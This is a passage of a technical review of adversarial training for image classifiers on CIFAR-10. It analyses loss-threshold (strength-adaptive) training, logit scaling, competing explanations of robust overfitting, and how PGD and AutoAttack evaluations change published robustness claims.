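With ρ at 1.5, an image is always past the decision boundary when the search stops if the model assigns probability to only two classes, such as cat and dog, but it may still be correctly classified if the probability is spread over six or seven. A single ρ therefore stops the attack before the model misclassifies some images and well after it misclassifies others. The logit margin loss, by contrast, is zero on the boundary regardless of the other classes.

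The meaning of ρ also changes with the number of classes. A loss of 1.5 means the model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.22. With two classes, this is always an error. With 100 classes, as in CIFAR-100, it is 22 times better than a uniform guess, which has a loss of 4.6. It would be unwise to reuse a value of ρ from CIFAR-10 on such a dataset without retuning it.

The chosen loss value also affects the update of θ. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is p − 1, which is −0.5 at a loss of ln 2 and −0.78 at a loss of 1.5. Apart from overshoot, every image whose attack reaches ρ = 1.5 therefore produces a gradient of the same size on its correct logit, about one and a half times as large as at max-margin training's threshold of ln 2.

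### Raising ρ from 0 to 2.2

Yu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with values of ρ from 0 to 2.2. They set the cap, ε_max, to 128/255 so that it would have little influence. At ρ = 0, which is ordinary training, natural accuracy was far higher than robust accuracy. The gap narrowed as ρ rose, and at 2.2 the two were almost the same. Above 2.2, training did not converge.

A model can have a narrow gap and still be inaccurate. One that gives the same answer for every image has no gap, since no attack can change its answer, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The sweep shows that ρ controls the gap, but judging whether a particular ρ is worth using also requires knowing how much it reduces natural accuracy.

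Yu and colleagues suggest that training fails when ρ is above 2.2 because robust accuracy should always be lower than natural accuracy. At 2.2 the two are nearly equal, so a higher ρ would require robust accuracy to match or exceed natural accuracy. This explanation fits the sweep, but it does not explain why the limit is near 2.2 or why training breaks down instead of settling where the two accuracies are equal.

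The loss of a uniform guess suggests another explanation, though the preprint does not test this inference. A model that ignores its input and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image, even under attack. If ρ is 2.4, every image on which the attack succeeds has a loss of at least 2.4, so the model could do better by ignoring the input. If ρ is 1.5, an image at the threshold has a lower loss than a uniform guess, so the model does better by using the input.

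When ρ is below 2.30, a model that guesses uniformly trains on unperturbed images, because they all pass the algorithm's first check, and ordinary training can then improve it. If ρ is above 2.30, no image passes, so the search widens to the cap of 128/255 for every image, and a model that has learned nothing has to start with the most heavily perturbed images allowed. Just below 2.30, the model can improve on uniform guessing, but the attack resumes as soon as the model has made a little progress, which might be why the practical limit was 2.2.

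Liu and colleagues provide some support from norm-constrained training. They proved that for a linear classifier, if the radius is large enough, the best possible weights are all zero, which makes the output constant. Larger weights raise the score of the correct class, but they also let an attack lower it by more, and at a large radius the second effect is greater. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but some of those in the experiments also ended up with constant output when the radius was large. In narrow networks, this usually happened because every neuron in some layer had stopped responding to any training image, so no gradient reached the layers before it.

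If this explanation is right, the limit should change with the number of classes, falling below 4.6 for CIFAR-100 and below 0.69 for a two-class problem. Yu and colleagues' explanation predicts no such pattern, so training on CIFAR-100 with a ρ of 3 would be an easy way to tell the two explanations apart.

### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive number leaves its predictions unchanged but changes the probabilities and therefore the loss. Croce and Hein point out that this rescaling changes cross-entropy, whereas adding a constant to all the logits does not.

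In the binary logistic model with a weight norm of 50, an input with a score of 3 needs a radius of 21.7/255 to reach a loss of 1.5. Doubling the logits doubles the score to 6 and the weight norm to 100, which leaves the margin at 15.3/255 but reduces the required radius to 18.5/255. At the original radius, the doubled model's loss is 2.57.

| Logits multiplied by | Radius for ρ = 1.5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
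| 0.5 | 28.0/255 | 15.3/255 |
| 1 | 21.7/255 | 15.3/255 |
| 2 | 18.5/255 | 15.3/255 |
| 10 | 15.9/255 | 15.3/255 |

Larger logits make the loss climb more steeply at the decision boundary, so the point where it reaches ρ moves closer to the boundary. In a ten-class model, the loss can reach ρ before the boundary, and then larger logits increase the radius. Suppose the nine wrong classes always have equal logits, and the correct logit's lead over them starts at 3 and shrinks by 50 per unit of radius. The loss then reaches 1.5 at a radius of 10.5/255, while the answer is still correct. Doubling the logits raises that radius to 12.9/255. The same rescaling therefore strengthens the attack on images like this one and weakens it on images where the loss reaches ρ only after the boundary.

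This makes a growing radius a less reliable sign that a model trained under a loss constraint has become more robust. In the table, halving the logits raises the radius from 21.7/255 to 28.0/255, although the model makes exactly the same errors as before. One can tell a gain in robustness from a change in logit scale by measuring the margin alongside the radius at ρ.

The scale of the logits can also disable the search. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model, where the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel and PGD achieved almost nothing until they divided the logits by a constant. The strength-adaptive search does not move a pixel whose gradient is zero. If the whole gradient vanished for an image, the search would widen all the way to ε_max and still return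 the image unperturbed, as if the model were perfectly robust there.

For their attacks, Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max { zⱼ : j ≠ y }) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 3 and the others have 1 and −2, the ratio is −2/5, and doubling all the logits doesn't change it. Like the logit margin loss, the ratio is negative for a correct answer and positive for an error. With at least three classes, a threshold on this ratio would give the same radius when the logits are rescaled. Yu and colleagues used cross-entropy, so their ρ means the same thing only across models whose logits have similar scales. The PreAct ResNet-18 models in the sweep probably meet this condition because they share one training recipe, but the assumption is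 riskier across architectures or with a different penalty on large weights.

### What the cap does

Yu and colleagues added ε_max because the search would otherwise never end for some images. They found that the loss on a few images stayed below ρ even at a radius of 255/255.

These failures are surprising because a ball of that radius contains every possible image. If the original is a cat, the ball also contains photographs of trucks. If the model assigns "truck" a probability of 0.9 for one of those photographs, it assigns "cat" at most 0.1, so the loss for the label "cat" is at least 2.3. So an image with a loss of 1.5 must exist unless the model is never confident about anything. The search more likely fails because three steps per widening are too few to find that image.

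Yu and colleagues tested how much the cap matters by keeping ρ at 1.5 and varying ε_max from 0 to 128/255. Raising the cap narrowed the gap between natural and robust accuracy at first, but made no further difference beyond a certain value. They concluded that most images were by then reaching ρ before the cap.

For their main comparisons, however, they used much lower caps and tuned both settings. The table gives the natural accuracy of each model's best saved version. Standard adversarial training at 8/255 reached 82.02%.

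| ε_max | ρ | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 82.97% |
| 9/255 | 1.5 | 81.04% |
| 14/255 | 1.3 | 78.40% |
| 14/255 | 1.5 | 76.80% |
| 14/255 | 2.0 | 74.63% |
| 20/255 | 1.5 | 71.89% |

With the cap at 8/255, the loss threshold can only weaken the attack, because no perturbation can exceed the usual radius and some are smaller. As a result, natural accuracy is a little higher than with standard training. A higher cap still keeps perturbations small on images that are easy to attack, but allows larger ones on images that are hard to attack.

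Natural accuracy falls by almost five points when the cap, ε_max, rises from 14/255 to 20/255 with ρ unchanged. If every image had reached a loss of 1.5 within 14/255, raising the cap would have changed nothing. Many images must therefore have stopped at the cap, and for those images the method was a norm constraint with a radius of 14/255. In these runs, the choice of ε_max affected natural accuracy at least as much as the choice of ρ, so the method does not remove the need to choose a radius.

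### The threshold and the true label

Small changes to an image usually preserve its true label, so a small norm ball indirectly protects that label. A loss threshold doesn't, because the attack computes the loss from the model's output and the original label, whether or not that label still fits the perturbed image. If an attack turns a cat into a convincing dog, a good classifier gives "cat" a low probability. The loss is then high enough to stop the search, and the model is trained to classify the dog as a cat.

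In the extreme case, an attack can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so none is more than 0.5, or 127.5/255, from the middle, and a perturbation of 128/255 is enough. The cap that Yu and colleagues used in their sweep of ρ allows this for every training image. The grey square has no correct label, and if all ten classes occur equally often, the best a model can do on it is a uniform guess, with a loss of 2.30. For a model that makes this guess, the square meets any threshold up to 2.30 for any label. Smaller caps can also cause problems, because the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 54/255 apart, and a cap above that allows an attack to turn one into the other.

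The search stops at the first radius where the loss reaches ρ. That radius is small early in training but grows as the model improves. Consider a classifier that always agrees with people and gives the class they see a probability above 0.9. An attack can raise its loss to 1.5 only by changing what the image shows, at least enough to make it ambiguous. Without a cap on the radius, training would keep penalizing this ideal classifier for correct predictions. Under a norm constraint with a sufficiently small ε, its adversarial loss would already be low, so training would change it little.

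So the more robust the model becomes, the more whether a perturbed image keeps its true label depends on ε_max. In the main comparisons, with ε_max from 8/255 to 20/255, the risk of changing the true label is about the same as for norm-constrained training at the same radii, and smaller for images whose attack stops early. In the sweeps with ε_max at 128/255, the only protection against this is that the model still makes mistakes on smaller perturbations.

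### The case for a threshold relative to the model

Yu and colleagues see the dependence on the model as the main benefit. Training at a radius of 40/255 collapsed for a PreAct ResNet-18, while a much larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, could still learn at that radius. They conclude that a fixed radius has to be found separately for each network, whereas a loss threshold adapts to what the network can handle. The threshold also adapts during training, since the perturbations grow as the model becomes more robust.

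They tested the first claim on four WideResNet-34 networks with width factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Under standard training at 8/255, the gap between natural and robust accuracy widened as the networks got wider. With ρ at 1.5 and the cap at 128/255, the gap stayed about the same for all four. They regard a steady gap as a requirement for a robust network, because a small change in the size of an attack should not cause a large drop in accuracy.

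This is good evidence that one value of ρ has a similar effect on networks of different sizes, at least within one family and on one dataset. A steady gap between natural and robust accuracy is more debatable as a goal. A wide network with 87% natural and 50% robust accuracy has a larger gap than a narrow one with 80% and 48%, but is better on both measures. A rule that kept the gap constant might prevent the wide network from using its extra capacity to improve natural accuracy. Users who care about a particular attack size would probably prefer the larger gap.

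Fakorede and colleagues also adapt the radius to each image, but without requiring a fixed loss. They start from the same observation, that one radius has very different effects on different images, and prove that first-order attacks raise the loss more on images whose natural loss is already high. In the logistic model, likewise, a perturbation of 8/255 adds 0.89 to the loss of the input that scores 0.5 but only 0.17 to that of the input that scores 3. Fakorede and colleagues compute the radius from the model's output on the original image, without a search, and keep it within a limited range, so it cannot grow indefinitely as the model becomes more robust.

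Zhao and colleagues rank the images in each batch by confidence, rather than using absolute values, and assign larger radii to higher-ranked images. In a two-class model, rescaling the logits leaves this ranking, and therefore the radii, unchanged. However, an image's radius depends on which other images are in the batch. And if the radius depends only on rank, the average radius stays the same throughout training, so the attack does not adjust to the model as it trains in the way that Yu and colleagues wanted.

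## Does a loss threshold prevent robust overfitting?

Training to a chosen loss value reduces robust overfitting but does not eliminate it. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments on strength-adaptive training, AutoAttack accuracy under standard adversarial training fell by 5.35 percentage points between the best and last checkpoints (saved versions of the model). It fell by 1.69 points with the best loss-threshold variant, and by only 0.68 with adversarial weight perturbation, which has no loss threshold.

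Researchers also disagree about what causes robust overfitting. The argument for a loss threshold is based on the claim that it comes from training images on which the model's adversarial loss is already low, but several other papers attribute it to images with high adversarial loss.

### Attacks that weaken as the model improves

With ε fixed, an attack raises the loss less as the model becomes more robust. In the binary logistic model with a weight norm of 50, an attack at 8/255 raises the loss of an input that scores 3 to 0.21. If training lifts the score to 4, the same attack raises the loss to only 0.08. Yu and colleagues argue that as such low-loss images accumulate, the model uses its limited capacity to resist weak attacks and resists strong ones less well. The last checkpoint of their standard model was slightly better than the best one against small perturbations and much worse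 against large ones. A loss constraint would counter this by enlarging the perturbation until the loss is back at ρ.

In a companion paper, *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), much the same team, looked directly for the cause of robust overfitting. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0 to 10/255. At small radii, most training images had low losses and the model did not overfit. At large radii, the training images had a mixture of low and high losses and the model overfit.

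They then fixed ε at 8/255 and removed images in different loss ranges. Removing low-loss images from the start of training prevented overfitting, but removing high-loss images from epoch 100 onward, when the learning rate drops and overfitting usually begins, did not. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with L-2 perturbations and with a larger network. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had been higher before epoch 100 and fell into the low range afterwards.

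This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems. The filter uses each image's current loss, so an image stops contributing once its loss falls below the cutoff and returns if its loss rises again. The model therefore can't fit any training image closely, which leaves it little opportunity to overfit, whatever the reason for the low losses. The experiment shows that overfitting depends on continued training on low-loss images, but not that those images are harmful because the attacks on them are weak.

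### Raising the loss at a fixed radius

Removing images also leaves less data to learn from. Yu, Han and colleagues therefore proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training, which keeps every image and the usual attack at a fixed ε. If an image's adversarial loss ℓ is below a threshold ℓ_min, the method raises the loss by other means; otherwise the image enters training as usual. Unlike ρ, ℓ_min does not affect which perturbation is chosen.

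One version multiplies a loss ℓ below ℓ_min by ℓ_min/ℓ, which raises it to ℓ_min. Training treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, since otherwise the product would always equal ℓ_min and have zero gradient. With ℓ_min at 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.3 gets a gradient five times as large, as if it had a higher learning rate.

The other version temporarily changes the model's parameters. It finds a small change v that raises the total loss on the low-loss images, then computes their training gradient at θ + v instead of θ. This does not guarantee that each image's loss reaches ℓ_min. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) works the same way but uses all the images in a batch to find v.

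The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for a PreAct ResNet-18, with ℓ_min at 1.5 for the two new methods.

| Training method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation, low-loss images | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |
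| AWP, all images | 55.54% | 54.64% | 49.94% | 49.69% |

Loss scaling almost closes the gap under PGD, but under AutoAttack the model is far less robust than one from standard training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to attacks that rescale the logits. That sensitivity could arise from the gradient with respect to the correct logit, which normally fades as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. After scaling, the gradient grows as the loss falls, from 0.78 at a loss of 1.5 to 1.30 at a loss of 0.3, and approaches 1.5 as the loss approaches zero. Training therefore pushes the correct logit up most strongly for the images that the model fits best.

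Yu and colleagues say the weakness does not matter, because they designed this version only to verify the cause of overfitting. But if PGD badly overestimates a model's robustness, a steady PGD score is poor evidence that its robustness has stopped falling.

Perturbing the weights only for low-loss images is much more convincing. It nearly eliminated overfitting on CIFAR-10, and natural accuracy at the last checkpoint was 84.77%, compared with 84.72% for standard training. On CIFAR-100 it cut the AutoAttack gap from 5.20 points to 0.38, though on SVHN a gap of 2.14 points remained. However, AWP also nearly eliminated overfitting on CIFAR-10 without singling out low-loss images, so the restriction was not necessary to prevent overfitting, though it improved accuracy a little.

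The usable range of the loss threshold ℓ_min may depend on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, values above 1.5 reduced robustness and eventually made training collapse, but Yu and colleagues could use 4.0 on CIFAR-100. This fits the suggestion that the range depends on the loss of a uniform guess, which rises with the number of classes.

### Best and last checkpoints under a loss threshold

Strength-adaptive training raises the loss by enlarging the perturbation itself. The next table shows how far AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 fell between the best and last checkpoints in Yu and colleagues' experiments, which again used a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

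| Training method | Best | Last | Gap | Natural accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 48.23% | 42.88% | 5.35 | 83.89% |
| ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 8/255 | 45.54% | 42.77% | 2.77 | 85.31% |
| ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 14/255 | 48.61% | 46.46% | 2.15 | 77.44% |
| ρ = 1.7, ε_max = 14/255 | 48.86% | 47.17% | 1.69 | 76.38% |
| ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 20/255 | 45.96% | 44.94% | 1.02 | 72.15% |
| AWP | 49.96% | 49.28% | 0.68 | 80.20% |
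| AWP with ρ = 1.7, ε_max = 9/255 | 50.67% | 49.29% | 1.38 | 77.91% |

With ε_max at 8/255, the loss threshold halves the gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints, but only because the best checkpoint is worse. The last checkpoint is no more robust than under standard training. With ρ at 1.7 and ε_max at 14/255, robust accuracy at the last checkpoint is 4.29 points higher than under standard training, although natural accuracy is 7.5 points lower. AWP does better than the loss threshold on both measures, and adding a loss threshold to AWP left the final robust accuracy unchanged.

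The run with ε_max at 8/255 also somewhat supports the hypothesis about weakening attacks. In that run, the threshold can only weaken attacks on images that reach a loss of 1.5, and images below that loss still get the full 8/255. Final robust accuracy improved only with a higher ε_max, which allowed larger perturbations on low-loss images.

It is harder to tell how much of that improvement comes from the threshold and how much from the larger radius. A run at a fixed radius of 14/255, also tested at 8/255, would help separate the two. Yu, Han and colleagues found that overfitting generally gets worse as a fixed radius grows, as did *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) on CIFAR-10. This suggests that a larger radius alone would not be enough to produce the improvement. But Yu, Han and colleagues tested each model at its own training radius, so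 their results do not show how robust a model trained at 14/255 would be at 8/255.

### Memorizing hard images

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute robust overfitting to the labels. The model is trained to be fully confident in the original class for every perturbed image, even when the image is close to another class and lower confidence would be appropriate. Such images have high losses at first. After the learning rate drops, the model memorizes them, and its robustness on test images falls.

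Part of Dong and colleagues' evidence is that overfitting does not occur at a small ε, where the original labels are more suitable. Yu, Han and colleagues used the same observation to support the opposite explanation, so it doesn't show which is right. Dong and colleagues also found that largely the same images had high losses in two networks trained from different random starting points (rank correlation 0.85). The difficulty of an image therefore seems to depend mostly on the image and the attack.

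Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each image and penalizes departures from it, so the model's confidence can stay low on hard images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint from 41.84% to 49.62% and reduced the gap from 5.90 points to 0.97.

They also tried co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other and leave out those that seem to have noisy labels, usually the ones with high losses. The gap fell to 1.11 points. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Yu, Han and colleagues, in which removing high-loss images did not help, although the two experiments used different rules to select images.

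In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images from easiest to hardest by their average adversarial loss throughout training. A network trained on the 10,000 easiest images did not overfit, one trained on 10,000 random images did, and training on the 10,000 hardest failed. When they trained on all the images, the losses of the easiest fell first, and the losses of harder images fell fastest later, while robust error on test images was rising. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

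*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ranked the difficulty of images by how often the model misclassified them during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.71%. However, removing the hardest images also lowered natural accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

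Lee and colleagues also gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, which hardly changed robust accuracy on test images. The correct labels for these images therefore added little to the model's robustness. In another test, a model trained without these images had 0% robust accuracy on them, while one trained with them reached up to 100%. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign of memorization. However, they had chosen the images because models tend to get them wrong, so a model trained without them was likely to score low on them.

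They recommend smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty instead of discarding hard images, so that harder images have a lower target confidence. Robust accuracy rose to 54.03%, compared with 51.99% when they smoothed every label equally by the same average amount. The advantage therefore came from concentrating the smoothing on hard images.

### Images that are already too robust

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, object to enlarging perturbations on images that are hard to attack. They measure an image's vulnerability by how much an attack raises its loss, and find that standard adversarial training makes vulnerability increasingly uneven. They explain this using the first-order approximation of the adversarial loss, ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. Training reduces the average of this sum over all images, so it can let the gradient grow on some images if the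 sum falls by more on others. They call this a "robust shortcut".

In Li and Spratling's CIFAR-10 model, an attack within 8/255 changed the prediction for about 20% of the training images. About half of the images kept the same prediction at twice that distance. For about 14%, no step of any length along the attack direction changed the prediction. Some of these images became unrecognizable to people while the model still gave the original label with high confidence. Li and Spratling argue that training has already regularized such images too strongly, and that larger perturbations would make this worse. They direct the objection at methods such as max-margin and instance adaptive training, but it applies equally to a loss constraint.

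Another attack might still succeed on the images in the 14%, because Li and Spratling computed only one direction for each image and extended it in a straight line. At a greater distance, a different direction might work. But the search in strength-adaptive training also tends to extend a direction set early on, so it would probably run to ε_max on many of the same images. The objection is strongest when ε_max is 128/255 and weaker at 14/255, where the perturbation is less than twice the usual size.

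To see whether uneven vulnerability is related to overfitting, Li and Spratling penalized changes in the logits between the original and perturbed versions of the most vulnerable 10% of images in each batch. Stronger penalties made vulnerability more even and improved robustness on test images. This supports giving more attention to vulnerable images, but the experiment did not test larger perturbations on robust ones.

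Their full method, instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training (ISEAT), combines AWP with a penalty on changes in the logits. The penalty's weight is 1 for the most vulnerable image in a batch and decreases with rank to nearly zero for the least vulnerable. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, ISEAT reduced the gap between best and last robust accuracy from 5.20 points to 0.36.

Li and Spratling consider this evidence that the opposite strategy, larger perturbations for hard-to-attack images, is "fundamentally defective". Their ablation suggests otherwise, since robust accuracy was 56.46% with weights based on vulnerability and 56.20% with equal weights. Most of the improvement over other methods must therefore come from the penalty itself and from AWP. They also acknowledge that ISEAT still leaves some images too robust. Since overfitting nearly disappeared anyway, these images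 are probably not its main cause.

### Which explanations are compatible?

The explanations based on low and high losses conflict less than they seem to, because they use losses measured at different times. Liu and colleagues call an image hard if its average loss over training is high, whereas Yu, Han and colleagues sort images by current loss. A hard image that the model memorizes late in training therefore also becomes a low-loss image. This would explain why the most harmful low-loss images were those whose loss had recently fallen. A filter on low current loss would also stop training on a hard image as soon as the model had fitted it.

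*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) compared the remedies that follow from the two explanations. By the end of standard training on CIFAR-10, more than 40% of the training images had an adversarial loss below 0.5. With weight perturbation on low-loss images, the share was about 20%, and with temporal ensembling it was in between. Final AutoAttack accuracy was 42.64% for standard training, 48.95% for temporal ensembling and 49.96% for weight perturbation. Combining them gave 50.46%, only slightly more than weight perturbation alone. The two remedies may therefore work largely in the same way, by keeping the model from fitting its training images too confidently.

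Hameed and Buesser found that weight perturbation reduced overfitting on SVHN but temporal ensembling did not. They suggest that temporal ensembling started too late, after the model had fitted the training data. Dong and colleagues got it to work on SVHN with a different training schedule, which is consistent with that explanation.

Researchers still disagree about whether easy images also cause harm. If weak attacks are the problem, training on an easy image should become harmful once its adversarial loss is low enough. If memorization is the problem, easy images should be harmless or even useful, as the pruning results of Lee and colleagues suggest. Other recent work has not settled the question. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features* lists both explanations and adds a third, based on the features a model learns for each class. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*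 (2026) names memorization as a key factor, along with sharp loss landscapes, in which small changes to a model's weights raise the loss steeply. The success of AWP is consistent with the explanation based on sharp loss landscapes, whichever images are to blame.

An experiment could separate these explanations by sorting images by both difficulty and current loss. Researchers would rank the training images by their average loss in an earlier run, then train two new models at 8/255. From epoch 100, one run would skip updates on easy images with low current loss, and the other would skip the same number of updates on hard images with low current loss. If weak attacks cause overfitting, skipping easy images should reduce it. If memorization causes it, only the run that skips hard images should overfit less. Similar improvements in both runs would suggest that the benefit comes from limiting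 how closely the model fits its training data in general.

Testing the loss constraint itself would take one more pair of runs that enlarge the perturbations on the selected images until their loss reaches ρ, instead of skipping those images. If this reduced overfitting no more than skipping did, the stronger attacks would have added nothing beyond limiting how closely the model fits those images. If Li and Spratling's objection is right, enlarging perturbations on easy images would do worse than leaving those images out.

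## How should models trained under the two constraints be tested?

The obvious radius for testing a model trained under a norm constraint is the ε used in training. A loss constraint doesn't set a radius, because the size of the perturbation varies between images and during training. The usual test at 8/255 therefore matches how the norm-constrained model was trained but is arbitrary for the loss-constrained model.

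Both models need to be tested at the same set of radii, because testing each at its own typical training radius would subject them to different attacks. The attacks also need to be strong enough that a difference between the models does not come from how well each resists one particular algorithm.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255 changes images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that detection seems to get easier at higher resolutions. This matters less for comparing training methods, since a detector is a separate defense, but it is another reason not to judge a method at 8/255 alone.

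### Weaker attacks on easy inputs, stronger attacks on hard ones

The best checkpoints from Yu and colleagues' 2022 experiments show how much the verdict depends on the attack. The test radius is 8/255 throughout.

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% | 4.36 |
| ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 8/255 | 82.97% | 52.87% | 45.54% | 7.33 |
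| ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 9/255 | 81.04% | 53.00% | 47.72% | 5.28 |
| ρ = 1.7, ε_max = 14/255 | 76.37% | 56.31% | 48.86% | 7.45 |
| ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 18/255 | 73.89% | 56.49% | 47.64% | 8.85 |
| ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 20/255 | 71.89% | 56.11% | 45.96% | 10.15 |

Weakening the training attacks on easy inputs (ε_max = 8/255) lowers robust accuracy by 2.69 points under AutoAttack, but the drop does not show up under PGD-20. Natural accuracy rises by a point.

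Among models trained without adversarial weight perturbation, strengthening attacks on hard inputs gave the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 48.86% with ρ at 1.7 and ε_max at 14/255. This is 0.63 points above standard training, though the gain appears six times as large under PGD-20. Natural accuracy fell by 5.65 points.

Anyone who tuned the thresholds with PGD-20 would choose an ε_max of 18/255, which is less robust under AutoAttack than standard training.

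The gain of 0.63 points is also the largest among the 19 combinations of ρ and ε_max tested, eight of which beat standard training. The preprint mentions no validation set for choosing among them. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.15 points for AutoAttack, but all the runs used the same 10,000 test images. If two models disagree on 15% of those images, the choice of images alone gives the difference between their accuracies a standard error of about 0.4 points.

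The comparison looks worse for the loss threshold if natural accuracy has to stay above 80%. Only three of the loss-threshold models without weight perturbation meet that condition, and their AutoAttack accuracies are 45.54%, 47.72% and 47.83%, all lower than with standard training. Only one loss-threshold model with weight perturbation meets it, and its AutoAttack accuracy is 48.38%, compared with 49.96% for weight perturbation alone.

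None of this isolates the effect of the loss constraint, because the AutoAttack comparison doesn't include a model trained at a larger fixed radius. The preprint's robustness curves do cover models trained at several fixed radii, and there too a larger radius narrows the gap between natural and robust accuracy. The abstract of the 2026 journal version by Yu and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect either, since it gives no figures and mentions only standard adversarial training as a comparison.

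Raising ε_max from 8/255 to 9/255 with ρ unchanged adds 2.18 points of AutoAttack accuracy, but none of the next eleven increases changes it by much more than a point. Yu and colleagues write that they processed easy and hard inputs "separately". The runs above 8/255 may therefore have kept the full 8/255 attack on easy inputs and enlarged the perturbations only on hard ones. If so, each row of the results tests only half of the method.

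### AutoAttack scores beside the original claims

Other methods that treat inputs unequally have had similar trouble. One of them, geometry-aware training, keeps the usual norm ball and changes how much each image counts. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) counts the PGD steps κ during which the model still classifies an image correctly, out of a maximum of K, and multiplies the image's loss by

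ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

The constant λ sets how strongly the method favors vulnerable images. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that withstands two steps has a weight of 0.998, and one that withstands eight has a weight of 0.002. The method then rescales the weights to average 1. This weighting is almost the reverse of a loss constraint with a high ε_max, which puts more effort into the images that are hardest to attack.

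The next table compares original CIFAR-10 figures with later ones from Croce and Hein, the RobustBench leaderboard as Croce and colleagues published it, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021).

| Training method | Original robust accuracy | Later robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2018 model | 47.04% | 44.04%, AutoAttack |
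| Max-margin, d_max = 32/255 | 47.18% | 41.44%, AutoAttack |
| Friendly | 49.86%, PGD-20 | 53.51%, AutoAttack, different network |
| Instance adaptive | 41.16%, 1,000-step PGD | Not tested |
| Geometry-aware | 53.76%, PGD-20 | 43.89%, PGD-20 corrected for logit scale |

Max-margin training was level with the 2018 standard model in the original figures, but it is 2.6 points behind under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Training at the decision boundary does not always lead to overestimated robustness. A max-margin model for L-2 perturbations scored 66.18% at a radius of 0.5 in the original paper and 66.09% under AutoAttack.

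Friendly training is harder to judge. The leaderboard model has 84.52% natural accuracy, well below the 89.34% of the best friendly model that Zhang and colleagues trained at 8/255, which used a different network. A TRADES model with the same type of network as the leaderboard model has 84.92% natural and 53.08% robust accuracy. The leaderboard entry therefore shows that friendly training can produce a robust model, but not that it also keeps natural accuracy unusually high.

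*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* also reports results for a model trained with friendly adversarial training, which had 89.16% natural accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 51.24% under PGD-20 but 46.14% under a stronger version with 40 steps and five random starts. The model from standard adversarial training fell only from 51.96% to 51.28%. Part of the friendly model's drop may come from choosing the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy on the test images, which favors checkpoints where PGD-20 happens to fail. At the last checkpoint, the drop was only one percentage point.

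Geometry-aware training lost the most accuracy, falling to 43.27%, below the 46.08% of standard training, when Hitaj and colleagues corrected the stronger PGD attack for the scale of the logits. The same correction weakened the attack against models from standard and friendly training, so the problem was specific to the geometry-aware model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, trace the weakness of geometry-aware training to its use of step counts to weight images. On one image, PGD stopped making progress after about 14 of its 50 steps, so the image counted as highly robust, but a better optimizer made the model misclassify it at step 15. Geometry-aware training gives such an image almost no weight, although it is vulnerable. They also found that the method did better than standard training against 100-step PGD but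 much worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

A geometry-aware model scores 59.64% on the leaderboard, but it used 500,000 additional images and a changed loss that also included perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The method it built on scores 59.53% with the same extra images and type of network but no reweighting.

### Why PGD can miss errors

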